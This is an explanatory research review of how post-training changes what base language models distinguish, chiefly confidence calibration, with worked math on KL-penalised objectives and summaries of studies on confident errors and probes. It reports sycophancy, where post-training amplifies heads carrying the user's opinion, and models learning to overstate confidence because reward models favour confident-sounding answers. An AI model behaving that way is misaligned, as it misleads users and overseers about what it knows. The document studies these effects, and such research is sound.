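# What post-training does to the distinctions a base model draws

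## What does a base model tell apart, and what does post-training change?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers make assistants and reasoning models in two steps. In pretraining, they train the network only to predict the next token, using trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and code. The result is a base model. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into one that answers questions and follows instructions.

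A good assistant should not produce the same text as a good predictor of human writing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model of human writing ought to represent the misconception, but nobody wants an assistant to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Post-training therefore has to change how a model's knowledge affects its output. This can blur the base model's distinctions between more and less certain answers, between questions with one plausible answer and questions with several, and between true and false statements. Anyone who questions or inspects a model to find out what it has learned needs to know whether this blurring happens and whether the distinctions survive inside the network.

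### Why a predictor has to keep distinctions

For each token of training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average loss over many texts is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. Suppose two openings are equally common. One is followed by "yes" in nine of ten texts and by "no" in the rest, and the other has the opposite odds. A model that treats the openings alike does best by giving each word a probability of one half, for an average loss of 0.69 in natural-log units. A model that tells the openings apart can reach 0.33. Training therefore works against merging contexts whose continuations differ in frequency.

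The pressure extends beyond the next token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* defines a belief state as a summary of the text so far that works as well as the text itself for predicting everything that follows.

This 2025 paper borrows a term from statistics and calls such a summary a sufficient statistic for the future. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a toy source that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. Someone who starts watching midstream and sees "01" can work out that the random bit is next. After "10", they can't tell whether a 0 or a 1 is due. The best forecast for the next token is fifty-fifty in both cases. But if that token is a 0, the one after it must be 0 in the first case ("010") and 1 in the second ("100"). A predictor that treated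 "01" and "10" as the same would forecast the next token just as well but go wrong on the one after it.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the network design behind current language models, on sources of this kind. They then fitted a linear regression from the activations (the numbers a network computes on its way to a prediction) to the belief states of an ideal predictor. One source had 36 distinct belief states, many of them with identical next-token forecasts. Distances between the network's representations of these states correlated strongly with distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) but only weakly with distances between next-token forecasts (R² = 0.31). The pattern appeared only when the researchers pooled activations from all layers, and was absent from the last layer before the output.

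*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves a similar limit, that for some sources an ordinary next-token predictor passes less than a full belief state to its output stage. So although an ideal predictor as a whole keeps every distinction that changes what comes next, any single layer may not. Training also pushes a base model to separate true statements from false ones only to the extent that different text follows them.

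### What each kind of post-training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but different data. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes each example as an instruction paired with a target response, with a chat template that uses special tokens to mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin. Only the response tokens count towards the loss. The objective rewards probability on whatever the demonstrator wrote. It does not reward equally good responses that the demonstrator did not write, or take into account the base model's preferences among them.

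Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from the SFT model. Developers sample pairs of answers from it, people pick the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns scores that predict those choices. The language model then writes answers, and each update raises the probability of those that score well. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the model moves away from a reference model, usually its own starting point. Because the scores are based on what raters liked, they reflect whether the model's probabilities match its accuracy only if raters happen to notice. The scores are a rough proxy even for preference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) note in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that annotators in two well-known projects agreed with one another on 68% and 72% of comparisons.

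Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. For one pair of answers the loss is

−log σ( β · [log(p₊/ref₊) − log(p₋/ref₋)] )

where p₊ and p₋ are the model's probabilities for the preferred and the rejected answer, ref₊ and ref₋ are the reference model's, σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the pull towards the reference. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. Only the gap matters, so both probabilities can fall while the loss improves, and answers outside the pair do not appear at all.

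Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks where a program can check the result. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under this name, keeps the RLHF objective and replaces the reward model with a verification function. With a simple right-or-wrong check, all correct answers earn the same reward, whether they come from a lucky guess or a sound derivation.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

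Korbak and colleagues point out that a model which only maximizes expected reward should put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or spread it over several only if they tie exactly. This degenerate solution would still be optimal with perfect exploration and a perfect reward.

The penalty does change it. The objective becomes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which is the average, over the model's own answers, of log(new probability/reference probability). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Take the derivative with respect to the probability of each answer, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and set it to zero. What comes out is log(new) = log(reference) + reward/β + a constant, and therefore

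new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward/β)

Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Take a prompt with three possible answers, two of them acceptable, and set β to 0.5:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 0.60 |
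| B | 0.3 | 1 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

C almost disappears, while the ratio of A to B stays at 5 to 3. The ratio would be the same at any positive β, because equal rewards multiply both answers by the same factor. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make this central to their account of what post-training protects, in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* In their account, the penalty preserves the reference model's odds among equally rewarded answers, and neither SFT nor reward without a penalty has this constraint. With β at zero, all A, all B and any mixture of the two earn full reward, so which one the model learns depends on the details of optimization.

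The protection is weak once rewards differ. If A scores 1.1 instead of 1, perhaps because raters slightly prefer its tone, the ratio of A to B rises from 1.7 to about 2 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.02, the same 0.1 difference multiplies the ratio by exp(5), or about 148, raising it to about 247 to 1.

Exactly equal rewards do not guarantee variety either. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that common settings, including a weak penalty and equal verifiable rewards, tend to specify a target with a single peak. This is compatible with the 5-to-3 result, since a rule that preserves ratios also preserves lopsided ones. If the reference model gives one correct solution a thousand times the probability of another, the optimum keeps that ratio. The objective then specifies some loss of variety, which better optimization will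 not prevent.

Real training may also miss the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests very simple models that predict each token from the previous one alone and so cannot match the ideal distribution. Under a weak penalty, in all runs from eight random base models, nearly every output became valid and the spread of outputs shrank towards nothing, although the same model family contained solutions much closer to the ideal. According to Li and colleagues, most current recipes of this type set β to zero. The formula is therefore better read as describing what a penalty could preserve than as describing released models.

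The formula multiplies the reference probability, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in practice when they rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B started with roughly a 3.5% chance of producing it and learned the task after about 40 steps without progress, while Qwen3-1.7B started at roughly 0.5% and never learned it. This practical barrier is specific to all-or-nothing rewards. They found that training with graded credit for partial success can instil behaviour that the base model almost never shows.

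### Measures, and three senses of "lost"

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it holds at 70% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, and 0 is perfect. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case (say, a correct answer) above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so post-training could damage one without changing the other. For example, a model that is right half the time and reports 99% confidence when right and 98% when wrong has an AUROC of 1 but an ECE of about 0.5. If the same model instead reported 50% on every question, its ECE would be 0 and its AUROC 0.5.

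A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds one for truth by taking the difference between the average activations for true statements and for false ones, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". A new statement's position along the direction this gives indicates whether the model represents it as true.

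These tools make it possible to separate three things that people mean when they call a distinction lost. It may be absent from the outputs: sampled answers and stated confidence no longer vary with it. It may be absent from the activations, so that no probe recovers it. Or it may be present but unused, in which case a probe still finds it while the answers do not depend on it. Output tests alone cannot tell missing information from unused information, and a successful probe does not show that anything downstream relies on what it reads. To establish use, researchers have to intervene, by changing the distinction and watching whether the answer moves. (Li and colleagues refine this into a three-way test that also tracks how much room a distinction takes up in the activations.)

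Sycophancy is the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The base model already has heads that retrieve the answer and heads that carry the user's stated opinion. Post-training amplified the opinion heads and barely changed answer retrieval. Someone who saw only the outputs might think the model had forgotten the answer.

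### Why base and post-trained models are hard to compare

Base and post-trained models are hard to compare directly because the same prompt may not work for both. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when prompted in chat format, so it was given plain text while the post-trained model was given the chat template. On introspective prompts, the word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the post-trained model's answers and under 9% of the base model's, but the difference could come from post-training, the prompt format, or both. The sycophancy experiments also had to reword "I believe the answer is…" for the base model, because models learn in post-training that "I" means the user and "you" means the model.

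A common remedy is to show both models a few worked examples and let them continue the pattern. Du and colleagues use four. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which tests how well models apply a written definition, gives every model six and leaves out the chat template. This puts the post-trained model at a disadvantage, since it now works outside the format it was trained on. In that set-up, the post-trained model with 32 billion parameters scored below its own base version, even though answers were judged against the consensus of post-trained models. Worked examples also do not make up for the difference in training. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) observes that a base model sees a handful of examples, while a tuned model has trained on vastly more task data. It calls a direct comparison unfair and looks for correlations instead.

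Chan and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that a base model's output may not be an attempt at the right answer. Textbooks sometimes give a wrong answer on purpose and then explain the mistake, and a base model can continue "Answer:" the same way. Its probabilities then reflect both uncertainty about the answer and uncertainty about what kind of document it is continuing. The objection is strongest for open-ended reasoning. It is weaker where worked examples have already established that correct answers follow, but it still applies to some extent.

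Finally, "base" has become an imprecise label. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for an open model family. After the main run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the base model goes through "midtraining" on 100 billion more, of which about 6% is instruction data and 8% is reasoning traces, many of them written by other companies' post-trained models. Dropping both kinds of data lowered the average score on base-model tests from 50.7 to 48.8. In a trial that included chat tokens, the base model began to emit them, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer parse the answers. The team therefore kept chat tokens out of the midtraining data.

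Most developers disclose far less. For some models, such as Qwen 3 32B, no base version is public. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cannot rule out that Llama and Mistral base models were trained on the output of other language models, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean exception. A small gap between a base model and its post-trained version can therefore mean that post-training changed little, or that the base model had already learned part of the change from other models' output. Olmo 3 offers one way around this problem because its developers released checkpoints from every stage, so researchers can measure a distinction before and after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR.

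## Does post-training make a model's confidence less reliable?

Post-training makes confidence less reliable in most of the open models that researchers have tested. The base version's confidence roughly matches its accuracy, while the post-trained version's confidence is much higher than its accuracy. Researchers look for confidence in three places, and how much information is lost depends on the place.

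Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words, or the option letter, of its answer. Agreement among samples is how many answers mean the same when the model is asked the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "80%" or "fairly high". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Users and automated agents normally see only the generated text, so they depend on stated confidence. Token probabilities help people who can access the model's raw output.

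### Losing the scale or losing the ranking

Expected calibration error has this formula:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here N is the total number of answers and nₘ the number in confidence band m. Researchers often use ten bands of equal width.

Suppose a base model gives 60% confidence to its answers on 100 hard questions and 90% to its answers on 100 easy ones, and is right exactly that often. Its ECE is 0. It gets 150 answers right, 90 of them on easy questions, and 50 wrong, 10 of them on easy questions. If ties count as half, its AUROC is 0.70. Post-training could change these confidence values in two very different ways:

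| Model | Confidence on hard questions (60 right) | Confidence on easy questions (90 right) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 90% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Sharpened | 95% | 99.9% | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Flattened | 99% | 99% | 0.24 | 0.50 |

After sharpening, the model is 95% confident on hard questions it gets right 60% of the time, and 99.9% confident on easy questions it gets right 90% of the time. Its confidence is therefore too high by 35 points on the hard questions and about 10 on the easy ones. The AUROC does not change, because it depends only on how answers are ranked, and the easy answers still score above the hard ones. Anyone with a set of questions with known answers can measure these accuracies and rescale 95% to 60% and 99.9% to 90%, which completely corrects the overconfidence.

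Flattening produces almost the same ECE, but no rescaling can undo it. Relabelling every 99% as 75% would reduce the ECE to 0 without showing which hundred answers deserve more trust. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), does reflect this loss, rising from 0.165 for the base model to 0.188 for a constant 75%.

ECE can therefore rise without any loss of information. Most of the studies below report ECE, but only some report anything about ranking.

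### Multiple-choice tests since 2022

The usual starting point is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which later papers cite for the finding that base models give well-calibrated predictions. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also cites it for the finding that RLHF can spoil calibration by "collapsing" the output distribution.

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took part of MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and recorded the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A to D. The plots show how often the options in each probability band were correct. The pretrained model's probabilities nearly matched these frequencies, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. The post-trained model had an ECE of 0.074. OpenAI compared the model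 only before and after post-training, so the plots do not show which part of post-training increased the error.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested LLaMA-7B's calibration at each stage of post-training. They fine-tuned it on either Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, or an equal number of human-written conversations from the OpenAssistant project. They then ran RLHF on the Alpaca version. They measured expected calibration error (ECE) on predicting ordinary text, predicting the names in Wikipedia passages, and answering MMLU questions. Instruction tuning generally raised ECE, Alpaca raised it more than OpenAssistant, and it usually rose further with each pass through the data. On MMLU, however, one pass through the OpenAssistant data left the model better calibrated than the base model,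 before later passes reversed this. RLHF did not significantly raise ECE any further.

That last result comes from RLHF run with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA to save computing power, but their instruction-tuning runs show that it also limits calibration error. RLHF that updates all the weights might have done more harm.

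Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, brought the comparison up to date with six pairs of open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Their design also addresses the problem of prompt format. They ran each post-trained model on MMLU twice, once with its chat template and once with exactly the plain text that the base model received. The averages over the six pairs are:

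| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, plain text | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

More than four fifths of the increase in ECE appears without any chat template, so that share comes from the changed weights. Accuracy rose after post-training, so a loss of knowledge can't explain the increase.

The effect of post-training on calibration varies widely between models. With the chat template, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in Llama 3.1 70B, and from 0.062 to 0.421 in Gemma 3 4B. Within each family, the larger model's increase was at most about half the smaller model's. Three pairs of sizes are weak evidence for a trend, and the post-training recipes may differ between sizes, but the results are a reason not to assume that numbers from small models apply to the largest ones.

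There is some evidence in the other direction. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that take images as well as text, before and after fine-tuning, on several sets of questions about pictures. Calibration improved more often than it worsened. However, two of the three comparisons start from LLaVA-v1.5 after the first of its two training stages. Its language component had already been instruction-tuned by then, so these comparisons test further fine-tuning more than the step from base model to assistant.

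### *The Alignment Paradox*

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions they had to answer in their own words, instead of choosing among four letters as in a multiple-choice test. The study put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Of these questions, 12,509 came from PopQA, which covers many obscure people, places and works, and 9,758 came from the quiz collection TriviaQA.

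The models always chose the most probable next token. Huang and colleagues measured the confidence of each answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They were most interested in wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%, because a filter that holds back uncertain answers would let these through. The table's third column gives their counts of these errors. The fourth, calculated from their counts, gives the share of all answers at or above 95% confidence that were wrong. Each cell lists the base model first.

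| Model | Accuracy | Confident errors | Wrong among confident answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
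| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

The number of confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35 after post-training. Two annotators checked 500 of them and confirmed that 493 were factual errors, so faulty scoring does not explain the counts. The errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, where a base model usually spreads its probability over several candidate answers.

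The multiplier overstates the change for someone who acts only on answers above 95% confidence, because post-trained models also give more confident right answers. Llama-3.1-8B went from 1,406 of these to 4,996. As a result, the share of its confident answers that were wrong rose about fourfold, while the number rose sixteenfold. In Qwen3-8B, the share rose about tenfold and the number 35-fold. Even so, fewer than one in twenty confident answers from the base models were wrong, as a 95% threshold implies, while at least one in twenty were wrong in every post-trained model.

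### Does the result hold up?

Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in every pair, and lower accuracy raises ECE even if confidence doesn't change. The post-trained Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 46% and an ECE of 0.26, which implies an average confidence of about 72% if the model was overconfident at every confidence level. The base model was nearly calibrated, so its average confidence was close to its accuracy of 55%. About 10 of the 26 points of miscalibration would then come from lower accuracy and 16 from higher confidence.

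Accuracy may not have fallen at all. In Huang and colleagues' breakdown by dataset, it rises. For Mistral-7B, for instance, it goes from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. These results and the figures that show a fall cannot both describe the same runs. Confident errors and ECE increase steeply in both sets of figures, which supports the direction of the main finding but gives little confidence in the exact sizes of the increases.

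Averaging over tokens can also give wordy replies higher confidence. Suppose a model gives the first token of a name a probability of 60% and every later token a probability near 100%. A two-token answer then gets a confidence of 77% and a ten-token answer gets 95%, even though the name is equally uncertain in both.

Longer answers can also lower the average, because the model has more phrasings to choose from. The base version of Mistral-7B answered in 3 tokens and made 186 confident errors. After SFT alone, it answered in 10 to 12 tokens and made 13. After DPO, it answered in 30 or 40 tokens and made 655. Because the answers differ so much in length, comparing these counts gives little evidence about the model's confidence in the content of its answers.

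The Tulu 3 models, built on Llama-3.1-8B, avoid this difficulty because their answers stay at about three tokens from the base model to the end of post-training. Huang and colleagues tested each stage:

| Stage | Confident errors | Wrong among confident answers | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

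Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability across tokens, and an entropy of 0 means one token has all of it. Every stage of post-training lowered the entropy of the first token and raised the share of confident answers that were wrong. This is the best evidence in the paper, because neither answer length nor a change of developer can explain it. It conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' finding that only instruction tuning makes confidence less reliable, so the stage responsible probably depends on the training recipe.

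Huang and colleagues also varied the amount of DPO directly, training the post-trained Mistral-7B further on 3,000 preference pairs. One pass barely changed the number of confident errors, from 1,615 to 1,630, but eight passes raised it to 2,409. This supports the idea that DPO contributes to confident errors, although eight passes over such a small set is a stress test rather than normal practice.

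### The bare-prompt control

To separate changed weights from the chat template, Huang and colleagues removed the template and gave the post-trained models a bare question. They write that the weights account for the "vast majority" of the rise in confident errors. Their counts give a different picture:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, bare prompt | Part of the rise that disappears |
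|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |

Removing the template eliminates most of the rise in two of the three models. The paper's introduction gives the remaining increase as 4.1 to 6.0 times the base level, but the counts give 13.7 times for Mistral-7B.

The bare prompt also differs from the one the base models received, although the text describes it as identical. The base models' prompt had an instruction to reply with only the name, followed by two worked examples, while the bare prompt contains only the question. The difference that remains after removing the template therefore reflects both the changed weights and the missing examples.

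The MMLU experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues is a cleaner test because the base and post-trained models read the same text, and it suggests that most of the damage comes from the weights. Both results may be right. On a multiple-choice question, the experimenter reads off the probability of one letter, so the template can have little effect. When the model writes the answer itself, the template also affects the wording of the reply.

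### Where in the network the confidence appears

Huang and colleagues then looked for where in the network the confidence arises, using a method called the logit lens. It passes the activations at an intermediate layer directly to the network's final output step, skipping the layers in between, to get a provisional guess at the next token. In Mistral-7B, the two leading candidates had nearly equal raw scores through the first 85% of the layers. Within the last few layers, the gap grew to more than 4 points, which makes the top candidate over fifty times as probable as the runner-up.

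Through this lens, any confident answer shows a late surge, and post-training makes such answers more frequent. The experimenters conclude that overconfidence emerges late, but confident right answers followed the same course, as did the base model's few confident errors. When making a confident error, the base model settled on its final token 87% of the way through the network, and the post-trained model 89% of the way. The experimenters had picked only answers that ended at 95% or more, which guaranteed a large final lead.

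A lens tuned to the last layer may also miss information that earlier layers hold in another form, as results in the paper's appendix suggest. At layer 16, halfway through, the post-trained model's provisional guesses were already much less spread out than the base model's. Linear probes on the middle layers also separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.79, and ten passes of DPO did not lower the AUROC.

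When a model is confidently wrong, the right answer tends to rank higher among its predictions if the fact is well known. In confident errors on TriviaQA, the first token of the right answer typically still ranked fifth or sixth among all tokens. On PopQA, which covers more obscure facts, its median rank was 16 in Qwen3-8B and 42 in Mistral-7B, and the models may never have learned those answers.

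For token probability, the evidence suggests that the damage is mostly sharpening rather than flattening, with some loss. Huang and colleagues took 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of two post-trained models, all with at least 95% confidence. Within that range, the exact probability still ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.66 in Mistral-7B and 0.72 in Qwen3-8B. Discarding the least confident fifth of answers in this range raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% in Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% in Qwen3-8B.

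### Agreement among samples

When token probabilities are out of reach or out of scale, a common substitute is to ask again. A model that names the same director ten times out of ten seems surer than one that names five different people. *Semantic entropy* turns this into a number. Researchers sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, so that "USA" and "The United States" count as one, and compute

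semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) · ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of meaning c, which the share of samples in each group estimates. Ten answers with one meaning give 0. A split of seven to three gives 0.61 and an even split 0.69.

Flattening is a danger for this measure because once all the samples agree, the score is 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. Drawing a few more samples seldom helps.

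Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51, barely better than guessing, in post-trained ones. When they resampled the confident errors with moderately random sampling, 68% produced the same false name.

The drop from 0.78 to 0.51 is hard to interpret because no table in the paper breaks it down by model or dataset. The nearest detailed results are AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.52 for agreement among samples, and those cover only answers with at least 95% confidence. Answers selected this way rarely vary across samples, so there is little variation to measure. If the 0.51 comes from a similar selection and the 0.78 does not, the comparison is unfair to the post-trained models.

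Cox and colleagues found a smaller loss in Llama 2 7B. They drew twelve answers to each of 1,000 questions and measured how much the answers varied in meaning, on a continuous scale rather than by sorting them into groups. The AUROC fell from 0.875 in the base model to 0.792 in the chat model on TriviaQA, and from 0.778 to 0.681 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Agreement among the chat model's answers was less informative than among the base model's, but still useful.

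Part of the loss came from repeating each question in the same wording, which made the chat model look more certain than it was. When Cox and colleagues spread the twelve samples over six paraphrases, the chat model's score on TriviaQA recovered to 0.836, while the base model's barely changed, at 0.881.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In the main experiment, all ten answers fell into one group on 40% of the questions. On those questions, variation among the samples could not help separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC was exactly 0.50. The entropy of the token probabilities reached 0.60, so it still carried some information about which answers were right.

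The 40% depends on how one decides that two answers are the same. Liu's main method compares overlapping word pairs. Grouping by similarity of meaning, as a separate language model measures it, raised the figure to 79%. Differences between methods matter less in comparisons that hold the method fixed, and these show a large spread between model families:

| Model | Questions on which all samples agree |
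|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, post-trained | 5.5% |
| Zephyr (Mistral-7B after SFT and DPO) | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 1.0% |
| Tulu 3 (Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, DPO and RLVR) | 0.5% |

A general warning about post-trained models based on Qwen3-14B would badly misdescribe Tulu 3. Yet Huang and colleagues saw confident errors rise from 63 to 852 in the Tulu 3 family. The two results come from different questions, and full-sentence answers to TruthfulQA can differ in wording while making the same claim. Still, they show that varied samples do not guarantee sound token probabilities, so an auditor who checks one should not assume the other holds.

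For Zephyr's base model, the samples did not all agree on any of Liu's questions. They all agreed on 1.5% of the questions after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from the same lineage are calibrated over meanings. A model is calibrated in this sense if the total probability it gives to all wordings of an answer matches how often that answer is right. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the base and SFT models were better. The paper attributes the difference to the loss, which rewards accurate probabilities in pretraining and SFT but not in DPO. Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were very well calibrated.

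### Stated confidence

One possible gain from post-training is that an assistant can be asked how sure it is, whereas a base model does not habitually report its confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the confidence RLHF-trained models stated in words was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. A model with distorted probabilities may therefore still give a usable estimate when asked.

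RLHF can also distort the confidence a model states when asked. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues (2025) found that models overstate their confidence more after RLHF than before it. They traced this to the reward models, which tend to score confident-sounding answers higher regardless of quality, so the language model learns to sound confident.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared stated confidence in their six pairs of base and post-trained models. They showed each model an MMLU question with one of its four options as the proposed answer, asked how likely it was to be correct, and repeated this for the other three. They collected a percentage, a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", and a measure called P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues had introduced. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the word "true" when asked whether the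 answer is right, so it is a token probability about a judgment. The average ECEs were:

| Method | Base | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Post-training made all three worse. The stated percentages also did much worse than the same post-trained models' option-letter probabilities, which had an average ECE of 0.22. The test is unusually demanding, so this does not refute Tian and colleagues. Three of every four proposed answers are wrong, so a model that says 85% to everything scores an ECE of 0.60. In ordinary use, people ask only about the answer the model chose.

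In the same experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model was more confident in an answer presented as its own earlier reply than in the same answer presented as part of the user's message. The difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. Only one of the four options can be correct, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the totals ran from 198% to 315% for answers in the model's turn and from 135% to 243% for answers in the user's turn.

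Sycophancy would instead make the model more confident in whatever the user proposes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it had good reason to give. The bias also appeared on mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without answer options. It appeared in OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.2 too, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points, but GPT-5.2 has no public base version for comparison, so this result doesn't show that post-training caused the bias.

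A model's stated confidence depends on how you ask for it. The same model can assign an answer 60% or 80% confidence depending on whether the answer appears in the user's turn or the assistant's, and neither number is the model's single true confidence. Moving the answer into the user's turn is also an easy partial remedy.

### What developers publish

The comparison in the GPT-4 report did not become standard practice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss and Olmo 3. All nine give results on dozens of ability and safety tests, but none reports calibration. The researchers offer this sample as an illustration, not a complete survey, and it does not cover the flagship models released in autumn 2026.

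Developers could report ECE for most of the multiple-choice, mathematics and coding tests they publish, because it requires only a confidence value and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, and they already have both. Only the developer of a closed model can run its base version alongside the assistant, but anyone can do this with Olmo 3.

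## Why are base models calibrated, and what undoes it?

A base model's probabilities for the next token match true frequencies because matching them lowers the pretraining loss. It is less obvious why its confidence in a whole answer should also be accurate. When asked for the capital of France, a model can write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Pretraining never adds up the probabilities of these wordings or compares the total with how often such answers are right, yet in base models the total is usually close to that frequency. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran et al.) proposes an explanation that depends on the pretraining loss, which implies that calibration can disappear once developers train on a different objective.

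### Miscalibration as avoidable loss

Nakkiran and colleagues group a model's possible answers to a question by meaning and add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. They define the model's confidence as the probability of the most likely meaning.

Suppose that, on questions where this confidence is 70%, the top meaning is right only 60% of the time. A simple change would then improve the model's predictions. On every question with 70% confidence, multiply the probability of each wording of the top meaning by 0.64, then rescale so that all the probabilities sum to one. The top meaning drops to 60%, and the proportions among its wordings stay the same. The average loss on these questions falls by

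0.6 · ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

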